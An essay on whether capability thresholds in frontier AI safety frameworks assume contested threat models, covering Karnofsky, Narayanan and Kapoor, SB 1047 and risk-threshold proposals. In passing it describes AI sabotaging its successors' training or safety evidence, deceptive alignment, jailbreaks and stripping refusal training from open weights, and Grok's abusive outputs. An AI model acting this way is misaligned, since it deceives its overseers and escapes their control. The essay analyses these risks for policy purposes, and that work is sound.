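# The Objection That AI Capability Thresholds Presuppose Speculative Catastrophes

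## What capability thresholds are and why they are called neutral

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if an AI model has a particular dangerous ability, particular protections must be in place. The "if" part is the capability threshold, or tripwire, which is a level of ability at something like making weapons or breaking into computer networks. The "then" part is the safeguards, such as limiting who can use the model or guarding its weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone with suitable hardware run a copy). If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must hold the model back until they are.

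Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, began publishing commitments like this in late 2023, in documents generally called safety frameworks. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a fairly detailed framework, and sixteen companies had announced plans for something similar, according to *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024).

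Supporters present these commitments as common ground for people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. The objection is that the thresholds already assume a contested account of catastrophe, so anyone who agrees to the "if" has also agreed to that account.

### One commitment in detail

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains one commitment from start to finish in his primer. His example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest, through his spouse, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

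The example rests on a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where AI makes the difference. Karnofsky argues that some of these weapons can be made on a modest budget, but that few people have the expertise to make one, and fewer still would want to. An expert might be able to coach a beginner remotely by exchanging photos and video. If a model could do the coaching instead, anyone with access to it could get expert help at any time.

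He sets the threshold at a model whose interactive advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He doesn't specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

The ideal experiment for testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold would take two groups of reasonably talented non-experts, give both basic equipment and the internet, give one group the model, and see who manages to build and release a weapon. The difference between the groups would be the uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model's help. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers approximate it. They can set laboratory tasks that use a harmless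 pathogen but pose similar difficulties. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model over Slack, which shows where in the process advice helps most. Or they can ask the model hard questions about biology and chemistry, which was the usual method in 2024.

The question sets are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them would almost certainly fail as a weapons adviser. But a model that passes may still be unable to guide a novice through months of lab work, which is much harder than answering questions. Karnofsky's solution is a buffer, in which safeguards start when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it. This is sensible if the danger is real, but it can lead a developer to restrict a model that couldn't have done the harm.

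In the example, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Training the model to refuse isn't enough to meet either condition. Users can find "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and anyone who has the weights can remove the refusal training. This is a problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Karnofsky sees a case for prohibiting the release of weights for any model over the threshold, but he treats the question as unsettled because openness also has large benefits.

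A developer that can't provide both safeguards must not deploy or even store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

### What the neutrality claim says

Karnofsky writes that adopting such a commitment "does not require agreement on whether major AI risks are imminent". People only have to agree that certain situations, if they arose, would call for certain safeguards. He offers this as a compromise. People who expect the dangerous capability soon get important protections soon, while those who expect it in the distant future, or never, can expect the commitment to amount to "little beyond running evaluations".

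The neutrality claim is right, within limits. People can accept a threshold while disagreeing about when a capability will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all, just as a town can agree to close a bridge when the river reaches a painted mark without agreeing on whether the river will ever rise that high. But the townspeople do have to agree that water at the mark endangers the bridge and that closing it is the right response. Similarly, the neutrality claim doesn't cover someone who thinks that the capability may well arrive and that these safeguards would be the wrong response.

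Karnofsky acknowledges that the wisdom of any commitment depends on the specifics of the risk, and he works through his example on the provisional assumption that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The critics want to argue about that assumption. They could also quibble with his suggestion to doubters that evaluations are cheap to run. A set of biology questions is cheap, but Karnofsky himself describes the more informative tests as expensive and slow.

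### The objection in three parts

Most of the critics write about AI policy in general, so their arguments have to be extended to capability thresholds. The extended objection has three parts: thresholds contain catastrophic threat models, they justify precaution, and they entrench frontier developers' view of risk.

People choose a threshold such as "could coach a novice through a bioweapon" because they already believe in a threat model, a chain of events leading from that ability to mass death, and not because they went through a neutral list of things that models can do. Someone who finds a link in the chain implausible has little reason to accept the threshold, even if it is worded conditionally. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, come close to this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They report that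 many opponents of a California bill found the justifications for it unconvincing because they did not share its "unstated premises".

Precaution means restricting an activity because of a harm that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan criticize precaution as a basis for government restrictions on what AI companies may release. They don't rule it out, but they say it needs a stronger justification than other policy, and an even stronger one when less restrictive options exist. They also consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention, so their objection would apply only weakly to a threshold that leads just to tests, and much more strongly to one that keeps a model off the market.

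The entrenchment charge is that a handful of companies will have decided for everyone which dangers count if lawmakers copy the first safety frameworks. Frontier developers wrote those voluntary documents, and Karnofsky hopes they will serve as prototypes for regulation. He would answer that he wants government institutes and outside experts to propose thresholds too, and wants rules stricter than the companies would choose. Some backers of the charge also want tougher safety standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security (2025)*, a paper on military AI, accuses AI technologists of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replace established safety methods with ill-defined ones in a debate now dominated by speculative existential risks.

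Others make the opposite charge, that thresholds assume progress slow enough for tests to catch. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts a runaway self-improvement loop within two to ten years, and this worry is natural for anyone who shares that forecast.

### Who the critics are

Narayanan and Kapoor have the most developed position. They see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, and they think people can govern it much as they governed earlier general-purpose technologies. They class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system does enormous damage by acting against the intentions of its developers or users, as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle whether it is.

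Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue against nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people or organisations can obtain powerful AI. They think it is nearly unenforceable, concentrates the market, and leaves society unprotected when that single barrier fails. They would focus instead on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm of any origin. One of their examples of nonproliferation is a ban on open-weight models, which Karnofsky considers for models over his threshold. They also say that compromise between the two worldviews is "unlikely to work", because a measure that helps to contain a superintelligence can worsen the ordinary risks of AI, though they exempt some policies, such as transparency, that help on either view. Their position on compromise conflicts directly with that of Karnofsky, who promotes if-then commitments as a compromise.

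The other critics, the evidence-first camp, hold that restrictive AI policy needs strong evidence of the risk it addresses. Seventeen academics signed the best-known version of this argument, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argue that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard, and they recommend studying marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. The two camps overlap, since Narayanan is one of the seventeen.

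This statement criticizes thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, not thresholds based on capabilities. It faults American and European rules for using compute thresholds on the ground that no solid evidence supports the numbers. The academics want a blueprint that pairs conditions, including specific model capabilities, with policy responses, which sounds a lot like if-then commitments. In a follow-up, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) added that policy should also help to generate evidence, and that disagreement among experts is a reason to speed up that work.

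Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), draws a more hands-off conclusion from the same idea. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's marginal risks, and that so far the discussion consists of "research questions and hypotheticals". He points out that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far stronger models have since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. His firm is still open to measuring dangerous capabilities. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office test whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or evade human control, which are the categories that worry the people who write thresholds.

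These critics could react very differently to a solid study showing that some model helps novices to make weapons. Such a study would largely meet Casado's stated condition for new rules, and it is the kind of research that the academics ask for. It might not change Narayanan and Kapoor's position much, because they already accept that the risk of bioweapons is real and that terrorists will probably find some use for language models. They would still put the main defences at the point where someone tries to buy the materials.

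*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), the main critique of the evidence-first position, warns against treating this coalition as a single bloc. It also reports that five of the seventeen academics had ties to for-profit companies, which the statement did not disclose. Karnofsky has ties of his own, so neither side has much ground to criticize the other's interests, and the arguments have to be judged on their merits.

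### The fight over SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, brought these people together. It would have required developers of advanced models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off models under their control, and it would have made them liable if those models caused harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

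On 7 August 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) sent *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, supporting the bill as the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The same day, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener to oppose it (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought the bill was skewed towards "hypothetical existential risks" and away from harms people could already see, such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes. She found little scientific evidence that advanced models lead to mass casualties, citing a paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

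Eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 August. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that SB 1047 focused on "speculative misuse" and could cement the dominance of large AI companies. Their concern about market power is related to, but different from, the concern about whose view of risk prevails. For weapons of mass destruction, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons. The academics published their statement on 24 September, using SB 1047 as the leading example of a debate without an agreed evidence base.

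Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that any such law must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then turned for help to researchers including Fei-Fei Li (Axios, 2024, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*), who had signed the academics' statement five days before. In a reply from the office of California Senate District 11, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, reported that Casado shared a stage in December with Dawn Song, another of the seventeen, and admitted that he had been "actually driving the conversation" on the bill, although a venture capitalist has an obvious bias.

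Newsom's veto of SB 1047 supports the case against capability thresholds less than it seems to. The bill picked out models by the cost and computing power of their training, and Newsom objected that this would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He described an alternative in which a system's actual risks are evaluated whatever its size, and testing for dangerous capabilities is at least an attempt at that. He also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

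### These critics don't think AI is weak

None of these critics predicts that AI will amount to little, though people often hear "normal technology" or "show me the evidence" that way. The academics wrote in 2024 that "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" were likely in the near future. Casado's case for light regulation depends on AI doing a great deal of good.

The most recent statement is even harder to misread in this way. On 10 November 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani, who is first author on the academics' statement, launched a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research and plan to test for it regularly. In their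 first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier AI agents produced. They think the pace of change is set by how fast people and organisations can adapt. Because they expect highly capable models to stay widely available, they want other defences besides nonproliferation and training models to behave, and they call resilience the most neglected of these.

Kapoor and Narayanan expected new benchmark records, so another one doesn't refute them. But they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change before doing harm, so they can't dismiss the dangers by pointing to slow adoption. Their case on misuse rests on whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on whether society can strengthen its defences in time.

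## Writing out what a threshold assumes

Whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders is one step in a longer argument, which runs from something a model can do to a catastrophe. The wording of a capability threshold leaves most of that argument out. Anyone who wants to test the objection against a real threshold has to write the missing steps back in. For deliberate misuse there are five:

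1. **Someone tries.** A person or group with access to the model wants to cause the harm and makes a serious attempt.
2. **The model helps more than existing tools.** The attacker gets further than they would have with search engines, textbooks and older software.
3. **The physical steps succeed.** The attacker obtains materials, makes the thing work and releases it. In a cyberattack, the equivalent is getting into the target and staying there long enough to do damage.
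4. **Defences fail.** Nobody stops the attack in time, and nobody contains the damage before it becomes catastrophic.
5. **The safeguard would have prevented it.** The attacker couldn't have jailbroken the model, stolen the weights or switched to another developer's model.

An analyst takes a threshold and its safeguard and writes one sentence for each link, in the developer's own words where there are any. The analyst notes whether the developer gives evidence for that link, merely asserts it, or leaves it out, and then asks which link the critic rejects. A critic who accepts all five links accepts the threat model and must be objecting to something else, such as who gets to write the rules.

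The list needs adjusting for thresholds about loss of control, where the first link is an AI system acting against its developers' intentions and no malicious human is needed. The other links carry over reasonably well: the system has to be able to do the damage, its actions have to take effect, monitoring has to miss them, and the safeguard has to be something that would have stopped it.

### The companies' own wording

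OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is the oldest of the current texts. OpenAI promised to revise it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, but *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using it to judge a new model two weeks later. A separate document for regulators, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dates from May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

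Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. For Google DeepMind, the table uses the 2024 wording quoted in Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), so that column is historical and should not be read as the company's present policy.

All three companies set a threshold for helping people without much expertise to make known biological weapons, so it makes a convenient comparison.

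| Link | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind in 2024, from Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | Non-state actors; novices with a basic technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | A "non-expert" |
| The model adds help | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021 | The model can "significantly help" | More help than "other means" |
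| Physical steps succeed | The help "enables them to create" the weapon | Help to "create/obtain and deploy" it | Help to "develop known biothreats" |
| Defences fail | Attacks become more likely and more frequent | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Greater ability to "cause severe harm" |
| The safeguard prevents it | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A strong argument that neither users nor weight thieves become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe | The company picks safeguards case by case |

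The companies' threshold wording asserts the second and third links but contains almost nothing about the first and fourth. Each company describes the attacker's skills, but the wording includes no estimate of how many people with those skills would try, and nothing about how suppliers, police or hospitals would respond. This gap is particularly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bioweapons. Applied to thresholds, that argument is mostly about the fourth link, because they would rely mainly on controlling the sale of materials.

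A one-sentence threshold can't reasonably be expected to include a probability. OpenAI reports that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are the estimates a doubter would want to see.

The third link also gets uneven treatment. When OpenAI discusses nuclear weapons, it points to physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment, and to the fact that some of the information is classified. It concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats instead. A critic can reasonably ask for the same attention to laboratory work and materials in the biological case.

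The wording of Anthropic's threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons contains a contestable premise. The threshold covers models that can replace the scarce human expertise that is "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that would otherwise need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists to develop a weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model that replaces the specialist is very dangerous if expertise is the main barrier, but it changes much less if the main barrier is production or testing, so someone could agree about what the model can do and still reject this threshold.

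The first part of the objection, that thresholds contain threat models, is correct, and the developers acknowledge it. OpenAI explains that it develops a threat model for each area and uses it to set the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) said it revised its novel-weapons threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". The current dispute is over whether those threat models are any good.

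Loss of control is harder to write out because the threshold involves several contingencies. Anthropic sets it at AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. It applies when such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The sabotage only has to be plausible, the system would have to be directed towards it (deliberately or by accident), and the result is a higher chance of some further event. Anthropic expects this possibility to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with how its successors are trained or with the evidence about their safety.

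Anthropic has at least started to write this one out. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case about misalignment in eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. The claims support a conclusion that the risk is low or manageable, so they don't prove that the danger is real. But a critic can attack a numbered claim directly, which makes it much more useful than a phrase like "catastrophic risk".

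### OpenAI's five criteria

In December 2024 Karnofsky observed that the companies had published their thresholds without explaining the method behind them. He didn't mean it as a criticism, since he thought that waiting for thorough research could take years. OpenAI's next framework went some way towards filling the gap. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention, as a "Tracked Category", if the risk meets five criteria:

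1. **Plausible:** it must be possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available around 2021 and without frontier AI.
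5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The critics should like the fourth criterion, which is close to the marginal-risk test that the evidence-first academics recommend. But it uses a slightly strange baseline, 2021, so a model released in 2026 could count as net new even if it added nothing to what people can already get from rival models. That baseline makes sense for measuring what AI as a whole has added, but it is less helpful for deciding whether restricting one more model would achieve anything.

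The fifth criterion excludes harms that society can notice and repair in time, so it covers part of the fourth link. Someone who believes society is resilient would probably accept the principle but argue that more harms are repairable than OpenAI thinks.

The criteria are weakest in their use of the word "plausible", which appears in the first and third. A pathway with a probability of 1 in 100 and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 could both be called plausible, and nothing in the five criteria distinguishes them. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient for a particular deployment, but by then it has already listed the risk and attached a threshold and safeguards to it. The company also frankly endorses precaution when it acknowledges that it may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

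The criteria fit self-improvement less well than weapons. The lower of OpenAI's two self-improvement thresholds is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The associated risk is that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, which isn't itself a harm to anyone. OpenAI uses this threshold as an early milestone for safety and security work it expects to need later. The harm is tied to the higher threshold, full automation of AI research, where the worry is that new capabilities could appear faster than OpenAI can oversee them and that people could lose control of the system. A reader has to accept several further steps to get from those outcomes to thousands of deaths.

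Anthropic describes its selection more loosely, saying it wants its policy to stay focused on the "catastrophic risks we prioritize most", by which it means something like an existential threat or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". That is a considerably higher bar than OpenAI's, and both are far above the legal definitions the companies must also satisfy.

### Where neutrality holds and where it fails

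An example with invented figures shows how far the neutrality claim holds. Suppose a safeguard costs $500 million, including the value of delayed or restricted uses, and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Two readers agree that the dangerous capability will arrive next year, but disagree about how likely the catastrophe is once the capability exists without the safeguard.

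The first reader puts the chance at 1 in 100. Her expected loss is $10 billion, so halving the chance saves $5 billion, ten times what the safeguard costs. The second reader puts the chance at 1 in 100,000. His expected loss is $10 million, so the safeguard saves $5 million, a hundredth of its cost. They agree about AI timelines, but she thinks the safeguard is a bargain and he thinks it wastes $495 million.

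In general, the safeguard is worth having on these terms when

*r × p × L > C*

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe given the capability, *L* is the loss, *r* is the fraction of the chance that the safeguard removes, and *C* is its cost. With the figures above, the break-even value of *p* is 1 in 1,000.

We can now add *q*, the chance that the capability arrives at all. If the developer pays for the safeguard only once the capability arrives, *q* multiplies both the benefit and the cost, so it cancels out. This is the strongest form of the neutrality claim, and it is correct. But *p* doesn't cancel, because it multiplies only the benefit.

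For the second reader, the commitment gets worse as the capability gets more likely, because he expects to lose *q* times $495 million by signing. He can disregard that loss only if he also thinks the capability is far off. Most of the critics introduced earlier don't think that, so an offer designed for people who doubt the capability has little appeal to them.

Two readers who differ by no more than a factor of ten on any single link can still differ a thousandfold about *p*, so a gap that large doesn't prove that one side is being silly. Suppose the first reader puts the chance of a serious attempt at 1 in 2, the chance that the model's help makes the difference at 1 in 2, the chance that the physical steps succeed at 1 in 5, and the chance that defences fail at 1 in 5. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 100. The second reader's estimates for the same links are 1 in 10, 1 in 10, 1 in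 50 and 1 in 20, which give 1 in 100,000.

This kind of multiplication is easy to misuse. Each figure has to assume that the earlier steps have already succeeded, because a group that has made a serious attempt with expert help is more likely to manage the lab work than a random group. Anyone can also make a catastrophe look impossible by splitting it into twenty steps. And there may be several routes to the same disaster, whose chances add up. The calculation is useful for finding where two people disagree, but not for settling who is right.

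The fifth link is *r* in the formula, and a low value can mean a safeguard isn't worth its cost, even for someone who is very worried. Suppose the first reader learns that attackers could use a rival's unprotected model instead, so that the safeguard removes only 5% of the danger rather than half. Her expected saving falls to $500 million, exactly what the safeguard costs. Anthropic now makes a version of this argument about itself. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its current policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reasons are that the total risk depends on every developer, and that a careful developer that pauses may let a careless one take the lead. The "then" part of a commitment therefore also relies on a forecast about the world,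 though this isn't the critics' argument.

### Three replies

The most common defence is that a threshold nobody reaches costs little. Under the formula, this is true only if all the spending comes after the capability arrives, and in practice some of it comes before. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic saying that its security and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to be ready for its next level of safeguards in time. He counts this as a benefit because commitments make companies prepare. It may well be one, but the company spends the money even if the capability never arrives.

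A threshold imposes further burdens when a model gets close to it. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it couldn't rule out that they had. In August 2026, OpenAI described a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models, while its largest planned run of that type remained on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. These measures were partly a response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But OpenAI extended the monitoring to all tool use by its Astra model once it decided that Astra may have reached the top cybersecurity threshold, about three weeks before it announced that Astra had reached it.

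If the commitment also has an up-front cost of $50 million, the first reader wants it only if she thinks the capability has a better than 1 in 90 chance of arriving, which hardly changes anything. The second reader, who already rejected it at every value of *q*, now has slightly more reason to. Up-front costs therefore weaken neutrality about timing only slightly. The reply fails mainly because it addresses the wrong doubter.

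A second reply is that any safety rule needs some threat model. This is right, and it answers the crude version of the objection. Fire doors presuppose that buildings catch fire, and that doesn't make them ideological. People who want no safeguard also rely on a threat model. In the calculation above, anyone who would release the model unprotected is assuming that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, and that assumption needs support too. But the reply doesn't make all threat models equally good. People who write fire codes have records of a great many fires, while people who write AI thresholds often have to rely on analogies, partial experiments and expert opinion because the events they are concerned with haven't happened. A critic can accept that every rule has premises and still ask to see the ones behind an AI threshold.

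In the third reply, Karnofsky agrees that if-then commitments suit only some risks. He proposes that a threshold should have a plausible threat model, call for safeguards that are hard to put in place, and concern a capability that might emerge fairly soon. It should also describe the capability precisely enough to guide the design of the hardest tests that are practical to run. The potential damage must be very high, meaning a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a "substantial likelihood" of one costing more than $10 billion.

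These criteria exclude some risks, and Karnofsky gives the example of large-scale fraud. If AI made fraud much easier, the first incidents would lead banks to spend more on detecting it, probably with the help of the same AI, and the losses would stay limited. This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience. Karnofsky also accepts the principle behind the sum, that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost. He counts delays to useful applications as a cost and calls the standard a high bar.

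So the two sides agree on the test but disagree about the estimates that go into it. Karnofsky's concessions help the critics more than they help him. His damage criterion gives dollar figures but describes likelihood only with adjectives. With a $100 billion loss and the same $500 million safeguard, the break-even chance is 1 in 100, and it isn't clear whether he would call that "nontrivial". He reports that none of his candidate thresholds yet had an in-depth public threat model behind it, and he expects that "judgment calls about likelihood and risk tolerance" will always play a large part. Sorting risks into suitable and unsuitable ones requires the very estimate that the critics dispute.

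Two supporters of thresholds can also apply similar criteria and produce different lists. Karnofsky includes a threshold for AI that makes professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it decided to handle persuasion outside its framework, through measures such as limits on political campaigning.

His best defence is that companies have no reason to wait for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before committing to safeguards, since they aren't waiting for one before building more powerful models. This is a fair point against a company that demands proof of danger but not of safety. But it is a weak argument for any particular threshold, since it would support a bad one just as well.

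### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

A more ambitious response is to start from the risk instead of the capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) contrasts capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

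Under their proposal, a regulator or company first sets the risk threshold. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the pathways from risk factors to harm (the same chain of links), and use it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold. That becomes the capability threshold, and the measures that would bring the risk back under the risk threshold become the safeguards. Day-to-day decisions still rest mainly on the capability threshold, because it's much easier to test what a model can do than to measure how much danger it adds.

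Other industries use explicit risk limits. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. By contrast, Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that AI companies had no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, so nobody could tell whether the existing capability thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level.

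The two readers can agree on a risk threshold and still set different capability thresholds. If a regulator decides that no model may create more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a trillion-dollar loss, both can accept that limit, including the reader who thinks the concern is overblown. Using their own risk models, the first reader calculates that the capability creates a hundred times the permitted risk, and so would set the capability threshold there. The second calculates a tenth of the permitted risk and sees no need for safeguards until models can do something considerably worse.

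The proposal therefore moves the objection without answering it. I think the move is still worthwhile, at least for a regulator who has to defend a rule in public. A capability threshold on its own combines a value judgement about how much risk to accept with a factual question about how much risk a model creates. Once the two are separated, critics can say which one they reject, and the result of a new experiment on a single link has a definite place in the calculation. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its newest model poses, and avoids locking in safety measures prematurely.

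Estimates of aviation risk can draw on an enormous record of flights. Koessler and colleagues call the estimates for AI highly unreliable, and warn that a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce artificially low ones. They recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. The problem has persisted. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally matching the evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries. It acknowledged that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard to match.

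Whoever sets the limit must also make several decisions before choosing a number. The first is which scenarios the limit covers, and a critic who considers rogue AI too speculative would leave it out at this stage. Koessler and colleagues themselves call AI evading human control a "more speculative concern" than cybercrime or bioweapons. The next decisions are how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of this.

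Uncertainty poses the hardest problem for the doubters. If a third reader thinks the second is probably right but gives a 10% chance that the first is, averaging their estimates puts *p* at almost exactly 1 in 1,000, which is the break-even point. The pessimistic estimate is so much larger that it largely determines the average even with a tenth of the weight. A critic who averages this way must be more than 90% confident that the pessimists are wrong to conclude that the safeguard isn't worthwhile. The critic can refuse to average, arguing that a number nobody can support shouldn't get a tenth of the weight just because someone has proposed it. That refusal is much easier to defend for some links than for others, depending on whether anyone has a way to find out what the number is.

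## Deciding which of the risks are speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor use "speculative" in a narrow sense when they call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They don't mean that it is far-fetched, although most of the politicians who used the word about SB 1047 seem to have meant something like that. They explain their sense of the word in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, using an asteroid and a nuclear war as examples.

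In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path was already set unless somebody deflected it, so the true odds were either 0% or 100%. The 2% came from the limits of the measurements, and further measurements settled the question. An analyst's estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, mostly reflects decisions that nobody has made yet, and more observation is unlikely to make it much more precise.

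Narayanan and Kapoor call the asteroid's kind of uncertainty epistemic and the war's kind stochastic. They call a risk speculative when the uncertainty is epistemic, the risk could turn out to be zero, and more research could settle the question. By this definition, YR4 was a speculative risk and nuclear war isn't. A speculative risk doesn't have to be small, distant or silly, and the definition leaves open what anyone should do about it.

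### Why misalignment might pose no danger

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They start from a well-known thought experiment about an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI takes the goal literally, works out that power and resources would help, acquires both, and ends up using everything people need to survive.

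Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no organisation would give a system great power before it had done well at less important work. If a robot sent to the shop to get paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A system that lacked common sense would therefore be rejected early, before it was given important work. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology.

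This argument works well against the worry that a system will interpret instructions stupidly. It has less force against the worry that a system will behave well only until it has enough power to stop pretending, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can inspect a model's internals and use AI to help detect deception. They also point to defences downstream of the model, such as financial controls, safety regulation and infrastructure hardened against human attackers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem "particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough.

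How well this holds up depends on how careful adopters are and how well the tests work, and there are reasons to doubt both. The AI Futures Project points out that the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and put it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. Answering questions on a social network has much lower stakes than running a power grid, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say that a bad system's faults should show up in minor jobs like this one. But they also expected bad behaviour to lead to immediate shutdown and redesign, and taking Grok down briefly only weakly meets that expectation.

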